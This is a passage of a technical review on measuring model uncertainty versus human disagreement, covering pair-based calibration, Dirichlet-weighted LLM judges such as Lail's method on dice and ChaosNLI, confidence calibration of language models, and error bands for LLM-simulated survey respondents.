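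In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extended the method to numerical answers, such as ratings from 0 to 10. For such answers, the covariance between the two predicted answers equals the variance of the true population means, which is the model-uncertainty term in Lail's formula. They tested the method on synthetic data and on acoustic and wind-tunnel measurements, where repeating an experiment replaces asking a second person.

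### What the guarantee is worth

If a simulator is perfectly calibrated on pairs, the average squared error of its predictions equals the average variance it reports. Johnson and colleagues use this to derive an interval: for at least 95% of questions, the true share lies within √(v/0.05) of the prediction, where v is the reported variance. This interval is wide, extending about 4.5 times the typical error on each side. If the typical error is 5 percentage points, it extends 22 points on each side, and in case B it covers every possible share.

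Real simulators are not perfectly calibrated, but a held-out set of pairs can show by how much they miss. Code one panelist's answer as y₁ and the other's as y₂, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and multiply their distances from the prediction:

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Because the panelists answer independently, the expected value of this product is (s − p)², the squared error of the prediction. With a prediction of 50%, the product is +0.25 if the two agree and −0.25 if they split. In case A these average to zero, and in case B they average 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16. A single product is too noisy to be useful, but the average over a thousand questions would normally be within about 0.02 of the true value. Two answers per question are therefore enough to estimate the average squared error over many questions, even though nobody can calculate the error on a single question without its true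 opinion distribution. Johnson and colleagues use the ratio of this average to the reported variance to widen the simulator's intervals where necessary.

Ciosek and colleagues studied how many pairs such a check requires. Calibration is defined for groups of questions that receive the same prediction, but a simulator may give every question a slightly different number, leaving no groups to check. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the simulator's outputs, which smooths the relation between predictions and outcomes. With n pairs, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Counting within a fixed set of bins achieves the same rate, as they acknowledge, so the main advantage of adding noise is that nobody has to choose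 the bins.

Their procedure can also repair a simulator without retraining it. Suppose a simulator reports 50% with a variance of 0.02, but both panelists say yes on 41% of the questions that get this output. The repaired version reports 50% with a variance of 0.16. Strictly, the guarantee covers only the simulator with the noise added.

### Pictures with fifty labels each

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, the part of CIFAR-10 with at least fifty human labels per picture. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each of ten labels. They first trained all the networks on a larger set with three labels per picture, then used half of the CIFAR-10H pictures for further training and tuning and the other half for testing.

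Two of the networks predicted pairs. One was a standard image network, and the other was an SNGP, a type designed to be less certain about inputs that lie far from its training data. The comparison methods were:

- an ensemble of eight standard networks;
- an SNGP with its own built-in estimate of uncertainty;
- Epinet, which feeds random numbers into a small extra network and measures how much the predictions vary;
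- evidential learning, which trains a network to output a second-order prediction directly;
- a naive method that assumes every picture has one right label and so counts all uncertainty as model uncertainty.

These methods all trained on the same pairs of labels as the pair predictors, but treated the two labels as separate examples. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the ten labels. The calibration error is the average gap between the two across groups of predictions with similar reported variance. In the harder version, Johnson and colleagues added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

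| | Reported | Actual | Calibration error | Reported (harder) | Actual (harder) | Calibration error (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SNGP, built-in estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
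| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Naive | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.521 |
| Evidential | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |

On the ordinary pictures, the two SNGP networks were equally accurate and had the same actual error. The reported error was almost exactly right for the network trained on pairs, but a tenth of the actual error for the other. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but its reported variance did not change.

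This is good evidence that predictors trained on pairs estimate the amount of model uncertainty correctly. It is weaker evidence that they identify which pictures the model is uncertain about, because a method that reported the same correct average for every picture would also have a low calibration error. The pair predictors also sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible. Johnson and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on the small dataset and added a penalty to discourage negative values.

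A second experiment, on language, does test whether the method can sort individual answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". They chose the training answers at random from true statements, so the answer for the same digit could be "That is 8", "That's eight" or a remark about its spelling. Each statement therefore had a low probability, even when the model had learned the digit.

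For digit 236, which the model had learned, it gave "That is 8" a probability of 1.9%, and this stayed at 1.9% when the statement was inserted as another person's answer. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, it gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5%, which rose to 4.8% after the same step. The ratio of the first probability to the second correctly ranks the learned digit (0.99) as safer than the guess (0.53), while probability alone ranks the guess as safer.

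If the model is calibrated, the chance that nobody in the population would make the statement is at most one minus this ratio, so the ratio can also be used to decide when to abstain. This limit mostly held in the experiment, and filtering by the ratio removed false statements at least as well as the alternatives, which included grouping answers by meaning. However, the ratio reached 10,000 or more for some malformed statements, when it should never exceed 1. The experiment shows that the method can work on text, but it used a language model with only 19 million parameters and questions with factual answers, so it does not show how well a large simulator would learn the method from opinion data.

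### Why ask more than two people?

Two answers per question are enough to determine the mean and variance of the possible "yes" shares, but very different beliefs can have the same mean and variance. Suppose that in a group of questions, 36% have evenly divided populations, 32% have populations that all say yes, and 32% have populations that all say no. The average share is 50%, the variance is 0.16, and pairs of answers split 18% of the time, all as in case B.

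Even three answers per question are too few to distinguish this mixture from case B, but four are enough. Four panelists split two against two on 4.9% of questions in case B and 13.5% in the mixture. The distinction matters to anyone who measures uncertainty by entropy, because the average disagreement is 0.47 bits in case B and 0.36 bits in the mixture. The average variance is 0.09 in both.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to any number k of independent answers. They call a simulator that outputs full second-order predictions higher-order calibrated if, among all the questions that receive a given prediction, the true opinion distributions occur in the predicted proportions. For example, among the questions for which the simulator outputs case B, the true population figure must be 90% on half and 10% on the other half.

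Observing a whole opinion distribution would take infinitely many answers, so k answers only approximate it. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks at a rate of 1/√k. It shrinks at this rate because the sampling error of small panels does.

Many uses don't need the whole distribution, though. With k answers per question, we can recover the averages of s, s² and so on up to sᵏ. Disagreement measured as variance is s − s², so two answers are enough. Entropy is not a polynomial in s, and approximating it closely takes more answers per question and a number of questions that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For this reason, Ahdritz and colleagues recommend variance for most practical purposes. For yes/no questions, variance and entropy never differ by more than 0.15 when both are scaled to peak at 1.

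They also show how to add the second-order prediction after ordinary training. Their method sorts new questions into groups by the simulator's existing prediction, collects k answers to each question, and replaces the single prediction for a group with the list of "yes" shares observed for its questions. If the simulator predicts about 50% for a group and most of the observed shares are near 10% or 90%, its new output for that group will look like case B.

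On CIFAR-10H, the average error in the estimated disagreement, measured by entropy, fell as the number of labels per picture grew:

| Method | Error in estimated disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 label | 0.50 |
| 2 labels | 0.31 |
| 5 labels | 0.16 |
| 10 labels | 0.09 |
| 50 labels | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | 0.31 |
| Epinet | 0.31 |

With two labels, the method only matched an ensemble, which seems to contradict the results of Johnson and colleagues. This is probably because the method computes entropy on each pair of labels as if the pair were the whole population, so a pair that agrees counts as unanimous and a pair that splits counts as evenly divided. The result is an average of 0.5 bits of disagreement in case A, where the true value is 1 bit, and 0.18 bits in case B, where the true value is 0.47. The variance measure has a simple correction for this underestimate, and the formula based on pairs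 already includes it.

Ahdritz and colleagues ran a further comparison on FER+, about 36,000 photographs of faces whose expressions ten people had labelled. With four labels per photograph, adding the second-order prediction afterwards gave an error of 0.14, compared with 0.36 for training on the groups of labels directly. The two methods sorted the photographs into different groups, so the comparison is not quite fair. The test also treats the ten labels as the entire population, so it doesn't show how well a few answers capture disagreement in a larger one.

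With a fixed budget, each extra answer to an existing question means one fewer new question. Ahdritz and colleagues don't settle which balance is best. The arithmetic suggests that a developer who only wants to split the variance should stop at two answers per question and use the rest of the budget for more questions.

### When panelists are not independent

All of these results assume that the answers to a question come from different people, drawn independently from the whole population. The method counts any extra agreement between the answers as the simulator's ignorance, even when it has another cause.

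Copying is the simplest violation. Suppose the population is evenly split, as in case A, but one panelist in five copies the previous panelist's answer. After one "yes", the chance of another rises from 50% to 60%, and the formula gives a model uncertainty of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05 when the true value is zero. Discussion between panelists would have a similar effect if it brought their answers closer together.

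Foglia and colleagues prove that if the second answer is always a copy of the first, the method returns the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 in both case A and case B. A developer who has only one answer per question therefore cannot make up for the missing second answer by duplicating the first.

Asking the same person twice cannot replace asking a second panelist, because people with settled views repeat their earlier answer. If the population is split into two fixed camps, the formula again returns 0.25 and counts all of the disagreement as model uncertainty.

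A less obvious risk comes from how a company assigns questions to people. In the evenly split population described earlier, one party is 90% in favor and the other is 10% in favor, so the answers of two people drawn at random differ half of the time. But if each question goes to a single office, and everyone in an office supports the same party, the two answers will differ only 18% of the time, as in case B. More training data collected this way would only increase the simulator's confidence in the wrong variance.

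Quotas can push the estimate in the other direction. If the company always pairs one supporter of each party to balance the sample, the answers split 82% of the time. The formula then gives 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.5) = −0.16. A negative variance shows that something is wrong, but a milder quota could cancel out some real model uncertainty and leave a plausible number. The safe design is to draw both people at random from the whole panel, separately for every question, and keep each from seeing the other's answer.

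Opinion panels can meet these conditions more easily than many other applications, because researchers can get a second answer to a question by paying for it. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once, so nobody can collect a second one.

### Correct on average, for familiar questions

Even with perfect data, second-order calibration applies to groups of questions rather than individual questions. Suppose a simulator gives the same output for a group in which half of the questions are like case A and half are like case B. It is calibrated if it predicts 50% with a variance of 0.08. This variance is the correct average for the group, but it is too high for every evenly divided population and too low for all the others. The interval that covers 95% of questions has the same limitation because, as Johnson and colleagues note, the true share on any particular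 question is either inside the interval or outside it.

The average also holds only for questions like those in the training data. A simulator might learn from surveys in which every question with a 50% prediction divided the public evenly, and so correctly learn to report zero model uncertainty for them. If its users then ask about local customs it knows nothing about, it may still report zero when the right figure is 0.16. The theorems don't rule this out, and Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting unfamiliar inputs among their open problems. Collecting some pairs of answers to the new questions would expose the error, because far fewer pairs would split than the simulator predicted.

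Jessica Hullman (2024) raises a more philosophical complaint in her blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, where she asks why calibrated predictions still seem unsatisfying. Someone who has only the prediction to go on cannot do better than to treat calibrated probabilities as the true ones, so for that person calibration has, in a sense, already resolved the model's epistemic uncertainty. In her view, the predictions still lack a faithful summary of how much anybody knows.

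She sees the same difficulty that Bengs and colleagues raised, which is that there is no ground truth to compare a second-order prediction with. The logarithmic penalty rewards a model for reporting honest first-order probabilities, but she cites their proofs that no penalty in ordinary training does the same for second-order uncertainty.

One of the researchers behind higher-order calibration replied in the comments that several independent labels per question often make the missing comparison possible. The reply is right about the training problem, since the proofs concern data with single labels, but it addresses a slightly different question from the philosophical one. Pairs of labels let us check how much the true shares vary across questions that the simulator treats alike. That variation depends on both the world and the simulator, and it doesn't measure belief about any one question.

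As a result, two calibrated simulators can give different estimates of model uncertainty for the same question. For example, a simulator that cannot detect a local norm predicts 50% with a variance of 0.16, while one that can detect it predicts 90% with a variance of zero. Both variances are correct, because each measures only the differences that its own simulator fails to distinguish.

That is still useful to anyone trying to improve the simulator, and Hullman mentions debugging as a reason to separate the sources of uncertainty. When Ahdritz and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10H pictures by the ratio of model uncertainty to disagreement, the pictures at the top mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up. People recognized them easily, so a better network could too. The pictures at the bottom were mostly blurred or ambiguous, but a few were surprising, such as one of a cat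 in somebody's arms that looks clear but had divided the annotators.

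## Learning how far to trust a language model's prediction of expert opinion

Developers can train a simulator on pairs of answers only if they control its training. Many do not, because they send questions to another company's language model and see only its replies. They can still collect some human answers and compare them with the model's predictions. The method Lail published in September 2026 uses a small regression to make this comparison and estimate how many real answers each prediction is worth.

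### Predictions with a weight

The method expresses a second-order prediction as a Dirichlet distribution, specified by a predicted opinion distribution and a weight. The weight is the number of labels the prediction counts as, where a label is one person's answer to one question. For example, a prediction of 50% "yes" with a weight of 5 counts as if 2.5 people had already said yes and 2.5 had said no.

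If the predicted "yes" share is m and the weight is w, the variance of the possible shares is

m(1 − m) / (w + 1).

For a 50% prediction, this is 0.25/6 = 0.042 with a weight of 5 and 0.25/101 = 0.0025 with a weight of 100. The total uncertainty is the same for both weights.

| | Weight 5 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "yes" share | 50% | 50% |
| Typical distance of the true share from 50% | 20 points | 5 points |
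| Disagreement, as variance | 0.208 | 0.2475 |
| Model uncertainty, as variance | 0.042 | 0.0025 |
| Total, as variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement, in bits | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Model uncertainty, in bits | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Total, in bits | 1 | 1 |

Real labels are added to the imaginary ones. If the next person says yes, the prediction with a weight of 5 becomes 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. The prediction with a weight of 100 becomes 51 out of 101, which is still about 50%.

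A Dirichlet distribution can't represent every belief. To match the average and variance of case B, it needs a weight of only 0.56, and it then puts more than half of its probability below 10% or above 90%. Its weight also grows with every label, whatever the label is. If two people disagree, its variance falls from 0.16 to 0.07, although in case B their answers give no information about which population is real.

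### An early use on moral verdicts

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) used this form to predict a community's moral verdicts. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote for one of five verdicts, such as "the author is wrong" or "nobody is wrong". The researchers also made 10,000 pairs of actions and asked five crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged telling a mother and grandmother to quiet their toddler in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

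Lourie and colleagues wanted to separate disagreement from model uncertainty. An ordinary network's output cannot separate them because the network computes a positive number for each answer and then divides by the total, so 2.5 and 2.5 give the same prediction as 50 and 50. They skipped the division, used the numbers as the imaginary labels of a Dirichlet distribution, and trained the network to make the observed vote counts as probable as possible.

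Like pair prediction, this only works with more than one vote per question. Two votes disagree 42% of the time with a weight of 5 and 49.5% of the time with a weight of 100. The median anecdote had eight votes.

The table shows the average log loss for RoBERTa, the stronger of the two language models in the study. Lower is better, and the last row gives the estimated score of a perfect predictor.

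| Training | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict only | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Vote shares, ordinary network | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Vote counts, Dirichlet | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Best possible (estimate) | 0.735 | 0.495 |

The change closed about 5% of the gap to the best possible score on the anecdotes and 10% on the pairs. But an ordinary network trained on vote shares did as well, so the gain came from using all the votes rather than just the majority. These scores measure only the average prediction, so they don't show whether the weights were right. The votes may not have been fully independent, because Reddit users could read earlier comments before voting. Any copying would have made the network's weights too low.

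### Fitting the weight from outside the model

Lail's method gets the prediction and its weight from different sources. A judge, which is a language model that grades other models' outputs in place of human experts, predicts what share of the experts will choose each label. Asking the judge to state these shares directly seems to be the right choice. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared this approach with repeated sampling in 120 settings and found that the stated shares matched human disagreement significantly better, although sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

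The weight comes from the regression. Let q_k be the judge's predicted share for label k, λ the trust in that prediction, and c_k the number of real labels of type k collected so far. The updated number of labels of type k, real and imaginary together, is

α_k = λ q_k + c_k.

With n real labels in total, the updated weight is λ + n, and the updated prediction for label k is

m_k = α_k / (λ + n).

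Suppose the judge predicts 50% "yes" and four of five experts say yes. If λ is 5, the new prediction is 65% with a weight of 10. If λ is 100, it is 51% with a weight of 105.

The regression predicts the logarithm of λ from several features of the question: how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels, and how similar the question's text is to that of questions that already have labels. It never changes the judge's prediction. Lail fits the regression by finding the coefficients that make the collected labels most probable. For questions with a 50% prediction, the fitted trust will be high if ten-label sets mostly split near 5–5, and low if they mostly split 9–1 or 1–9. Split pairs provide the same evidence.

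Model uncertainty is then the mutual information from the entropy split:

model uncertainty = H(m) − [ψ(λ + n + 1) − Σ m_k ψ(α_k + 1)].

H(m) is the total uncertainty, and the bracket is the disagreement. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). A developer can calculate all of this without calling the judge again.

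Ranking questions by model uncertainty instead of entropy can reverse the order in which a developer would send them to experts. A 50% prediction with a weight of 100 has more entropy than an 80% prediction with a weight of 2 (1 bit against 0.72), but less model uncertainty (0.007 bits against 0.24). The developer would therefore learn far more from another label on the second question.

### Dice with known odds

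Lail needed questions with known answer distributions to test whether the two estimates measure what they should. The first experiment therefore used 500 simulated three-sided dice, each with its own bias. Each roll stands for one expert's label, so a fair die corresponds to a divided panel and a heavily loaded die to near agreement. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would come out. The descriptions ranged from no information to almost complete information about the bias. Lail then gave the method up to ten actual rolls per die.

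The estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the true error. The estimate of model uncertainty had a correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. Each estimate tracked its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other's target. As more rolls came in, the average model uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

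This separation is cleaner than most of the methods in earlier sections achieved, but the test was favorable. The regression received each description's category as a feature, so it had direct information about how much the judge could know. No such feature exists for a real question about values. Total uncertainty also correlated fairly well with the error (0.57), because this judge predicted equal odds whenever it had no information. Lail acknowledges that dice are therefore a poor test of whether the separation helps decide where to buy labels.

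It is also unclear whether the update rule predicts better than the judge could alone. Lail gave the judge the rolls and asked it to update its own prediction. The paper concludes that the judge did worse than the update rule, but the printed errors are 0.258 for the judge and 0.262 for the rule, so the judge did slightly better. Without the description category, the rule's error was 0.307.

### Buying labels for ChaosNLI

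The second experiment used real disagreement, from 3,113 ChaosNLI sentence pairs with 100 labels each. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one pair, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the question is whether the person "is falling to safety". Fifty annotators said this definitely follows, and fifty said it may or may not.

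Careless answers would look like disagreement, so Nie and colleagues screened their workers with pairs on which almost everyone agrees. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test. Similar pairs made up a tenth of the later work, and the system blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. Given these checks, carelessness probably does not explain most of the disagreement. However, Nie and colleagues told workers to choose the best category even if uncertain, so a hesitant answer counts the same as a firm one. They also warned workers that low estimated accuracy could lead to disqualification, which may have led some to choose the answer they expected others to give.

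Lail set aside half of each pair's labels for evaluation. The method started with zero to ten labels per pair from the other half. Each rule then chose a tenth of the pairs (311) to receive more labels. A rule's score is the total reduction in error from those labels, where error is the distance between the predicted and observed label shares and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
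|---|---|
| Highest model uncertainty (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Largest variance of the estimate | 12.1 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by model uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which was no better than choosing at random. But asking about the pairs with the fewest labels did as well as ranking by model uncertainty. The two differed by 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1.

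This happened because the fitted trust barely varied. The regression treated almost every prediction as equivalent to about five labels, typically between four and six. Lail had set up the experiment so that the number of real labels varied from zero to ten, so the weights differed mainly because some pairs already had more labels than others. The four rules that take this number into account when choosing scored between 12.1 and 15.0, and the four that don't scored between 6.9 and 8.3.

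The experiment therefore supports only the claim that entropy is a poor guide when some questions already have more labels than others. It doesn't show that the regression can find the questions on which a judge's predictions deserve little trust. If a developer started with no labels and trust varied just as little across questions, the method would have almost no advantage over entropy. In Lail's simulations, the advantage disappears when every question has the same trust and the same number of labels.

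The comparison with entropy also needs some caution. The paper reports that Lail had planned, before the experiment, to judge the method by the "expected gain" rule, whose advantage of 4.5 over entropy was inconclusive. Mutual information, one of several other rules compared, had an advantage of 6.8, with an interval from 1.7 to 11.9. The paper also reports that the results were inconclusive at smaller budgets and that the advantage was larger at twice the budget.

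Lail works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI applications, as described in Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The company therefore has a commercial interest in methods like this one.

A better test would use questions that range from very familiar to very unfamiliar for the judge, with many labels for each question. Lail knows of no public dataset that has both. Moral and political questions from many countries seem a good basis for one, since a language model's training data probably contains much more about opinion in some countries than in others.

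### Does stated confidence help?

A simpler approach would be to ask the judge how confident it is. In the dice experiment, the judge's stated confidence had little to do with its error:

| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The paper gives two figures for the directional descriptions. In the first two rows, the judge may have assumed a fair die when it had no information, and its confidence fell sharply once the description mentioned that the die was weighted. The last row is harder to explain, because the judge's confidence was only 15 even though its predictions were almost perfect. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly *higher* error, with a correlation of 0.22.

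Rewording the prompt was no more informative. When the judge had no information about the die, its predictions for three versions of the prompt still agreed to about the fourth decimal place, so consistent answers can be guesses.

On ChaosNLI, the judge's confidence averaged 90, but its predicted shares differed from the human shares by 0.458 on average, about three times the 0.158 expected from sampling error alone. Error tended to be slightly lower when confidence was higher, but the correlation (−0.13) was too weak to be useful.

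Poor confidence scores might still be useful as a feature in the regression. In one of Lail's simulations, the judge's stated confidence was higher where its predictions were worse. The regression learned to trust the judge less when its stated confidence was higher, and the method kept its full advantage over entropy. The method failed only when confidence carried no information and nothing else indicated how good the predictions were. The regression would also have trouble with the pattern in the dice table, because it can learn that trust rises with confidence or that it falls, but not that it is low at both ends of the scale and high at 15.

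Some other models state their confidence more accurately than this judge, at least on tasks with an answer key. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models to label texts and state their confidence on 15 main tasks, such as detecting persuasion or misinformation. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct labels. The median gap over the tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model Lail used, ranked in the middle at 0.216. Lail's results may therefore understate how reliable stated confidence is in the best current models.

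A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another, though. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model whose maker trained it to give calibrated confidence. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items, but only 38% of its labels for those items were correct.

Even well-calibrated confidence may not indicate how much people disagree. For one of the tasks, on politeness, five annotators scored each text separately. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the spread of these scores with the stated confidence of six models, including three well-calibrated Claude models. The correlations were all between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models were, if anything, slightly *more* confident where people disagreed more.

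This isn't necessarily a fault in the confidence scores. For the two models whose accuracy was compared with disagreement, Jev and Claude Opus 5, accuracy didn't depend on how much the annotators disagreed either, and a calibrated score should follow accuracy. The scores estimated how likely the label was to match the answer key. The result comes from only one task, but it shows that users can't assume a calibrated model will be less confident about divisive questions.

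### Training confidence to match agreement

Researchers can train a model to lower its confidence when people disagree. Lu, Ji and colleagues did this in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (May 2026) with two open 8-billion-parameter models. The models judged whether a reply was sarcastic, whether a text expressed positive or negative emotion, and whether a post was offensive. Each text had three to six human labels. The models gave a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

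After a first phase of training on examples, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which generates several outputs for each text and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the reward is for the rationale. The rest depends on how closely the confidence matches the human votes:

reward = 1 − |share implied by the model − share among the annotators|.

If 60% of the annotators called a post offensive, the model gets the full reward of 1 for answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 0.7 for the same answer with a confidence of 0.9.

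The training brought the implied share closer to the human share, as intended. Averaged over both models and all three tasks, the distance between the two was 0.23 after ordinary training on majority labels, 0.16 when the training examples also included a rationale and a confidence, and 0.15 with the full method. Accuracy did not fall. As in *Scruples*, most of the improvement came before the more elaborate part of the method was added.

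With only five annotators per text, there may be little room left for improvement. Even a model that predicted the population share exactly would miss the observed share by about 0.13 on average if the population share was 80%, and by about 0.19 if it was 50%.

After this training, however, the confidence score predicts how much people agree, instead of measuring the model's own uncertainty. In case B, the model can predict that 90% of the population will agree, but not whether they will say yes or no. A confidence of 0.9 would correctly describe the agreement, but the chosen label would be wrong half of the time. In case A, the correct confidence is 0.5, even though the model has no uncertainty left to reduce. A user who read these scores as measures of the model's uncertainty would send case A to a real panel instead of case B.

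The reward does not discourage the 0.9. In case B, a model that implies a "yes" share of 50% is always off by 40 points. A model that implies 90% is exactly right half the time and off by 80 points otherwise, so its average error is also 40 points and its expected reward is the same. If the evidence even slightly favored the "yes" population, implying 90% would get a higher expected reward than implying 50%. A squared penalty would favor the average of the possible shares, which is 50%, the same output as in case A.

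The same problem appears when the trained model is used on unfamiliar material. Lu and colleagues tested the Qwen model on sarcasm after training it only on offensive posts. Its average distance from the human shares was 0.26, compared with 0.15 when it had been trained on sarcasm. Users can't detect this loss of reliability from the output, because a confidence near 0.5 already means that people disagree.

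A developer could still use such a model as the judge in Lail's method. The model's score would serve as the predicted opinion distribution, and real labels would determine the weight it gets. If the model kept predicting 90% "yes" on a group of questions while the panels voted 9–1 for "yes" on some and 9–1 for "no" on others, the fitted trust for that group would fall.

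## Error bands for surveys answered by language models

Lail's judge directly estimates what share of experts would choose each label. Researchers who simulate surveys more often have a language model answer as one respondent at a time. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) describe a person in the prompt, using twelve characteristics of a real respondent, such as age, income and religion. One example is a single white woman under 30 from the western United States who left college without a degree, earns less than $30,000 a year and considers herself liberal. The model is told to answer a survey question as that person would, and it picks one of the numbered answers. Repeating this with new descriptions gives a simulated sample of any size.

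The simulated answers vary because the respondents' descriptions vary and because the model's output is partly random. If 60% of the simulated respondents say yes, the model is in effect predicting a 60–40 split in the population. The spread of the answers is therefore the model's estimate of how much people disagree, not a measure of the error in that estimate.

### More respondents, same bias

Suppose the population is evenly split, but the model answers "yes" for 60% of the people it plays. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the simulated share. If exactly 60% of the simulated sample answers "yes", the interval is centered 10 percentage points above the true share.

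| | 50 simulated respondents | 1,000 simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval | 46% to 74% | 57% to 63% |
| Typical sampling error | 7 points | 1.5 points |
| Bias | 10 points | 10 points |
| Typical total error | 12 points | 10 points |
| Chance that such an interval contains 50% | 66% | almost zero |

The total error comes from a formula in a review by Hou and Wang (2026), *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*:

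average squared error = σ²/M + bias².

M is the number of simulated respondents and σ² is the variance of one simulated answer, which is 0.24 at 60%. Only the first term shrinks as M grows. Going from 50 to 1,000 respondents makes the interval more than four times narrower but barely improves the estimate.

A smaller bias causes the same problem, but it takes more simulated respondents to do so. Hou and Wang calculate an example in which the true share is 45% and the simulated share is 50%. A 95% interval then contains the true share 81% of the time with 100 simulated respondents and 11% of the time with 1,000.

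A total that looks right can also hide a large bias. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another, equally large group say yes, so the overall share is 50%. A simulation predicts 40% and 80% for the two groups, but draws 70% of its respondents from the first. Its total is 52%, only 2 points off. Correcting the mix of respondents raises the total to 60%, because the excess of respondents from the first group no longer offsets the overestimates in both groups.

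### Choosing how many respondents to simulate

Huang, Wu and Wang proposed a way to get honest intervals from a biased simulator. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, and expanded it in June 2026. The method uses older questions with real human answers to decide how many respondents to simulate for a new one:

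1. Collect questions that resemble the new one and already have many human answers. Simulate a large number of respondents for each.
2. For every sample size k, build an interval for each old question from its first k simulated answers. The interval is the simulated average ± z·s·√(C/k), where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The factor C is greater than 1 and makes the interval wider than usual.
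3. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
4. Choose the largest k for which this happens on at most 2.5% of the questions, both at k and at every smaller sample size.
5. Simulate exactly k respondents for the new question and report the interval.

The limit in step 4 is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human average is only an estimate of the true figure. When an interval misses the true figure, the human average lies even further from the interval about half of the time, so the observed misses are at least half of the real ones.

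The factor C is necessary because any bias pushes an ordinary interval below 95% coverage (the share of intervals that contain the truth), whatever the sample size. Suppose the simulator is 10 points too high on every question, as in the table, and C is 2. The largest sample that still gives 95% coverage is then about 30, and the interval extends about 25 points on each side. The method keeps the sample small so that the allowance for sampling error is large enough to cover the bias as well.

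A survey of 15 real people would give an interval of that width, since k/C is the size of an ordinary sample with the same interval. Huang and colleagues interpret k/C as the number of human respondents the model is equivalent to. They imagine the model as a call center where a fixed number of people, drawn at random from the population, take turns answering the queries. The model's bias is then the sampling error of this small hidden panel, and k/C estimates how many people are in it.

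The coverage guarantee assumes that the new question and the old ones are independent random draws from the same collection. With m old questions and human averages that are equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the coverage of a 95% interval is at least

95% − √(2/m).

This holds for any language model, because a poor one gets a wider interval. But the second term shrinks slowly and is still 9 points with 231 old questions, so the theorem guarantees only about 86% coverage.

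### How many people is a model worth?

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. They used 385 questions from OpinionQA, which comes from Pew Research Center surveys of the US public. Each question has at least 400 human answers and five ordered options, which they converted to scores between −1 and 1. The second dataset, EEDI, contains pupils' answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions on an educational website. For each of its 412 questions, the method had to estimate the share of pupils who would answer correctly.

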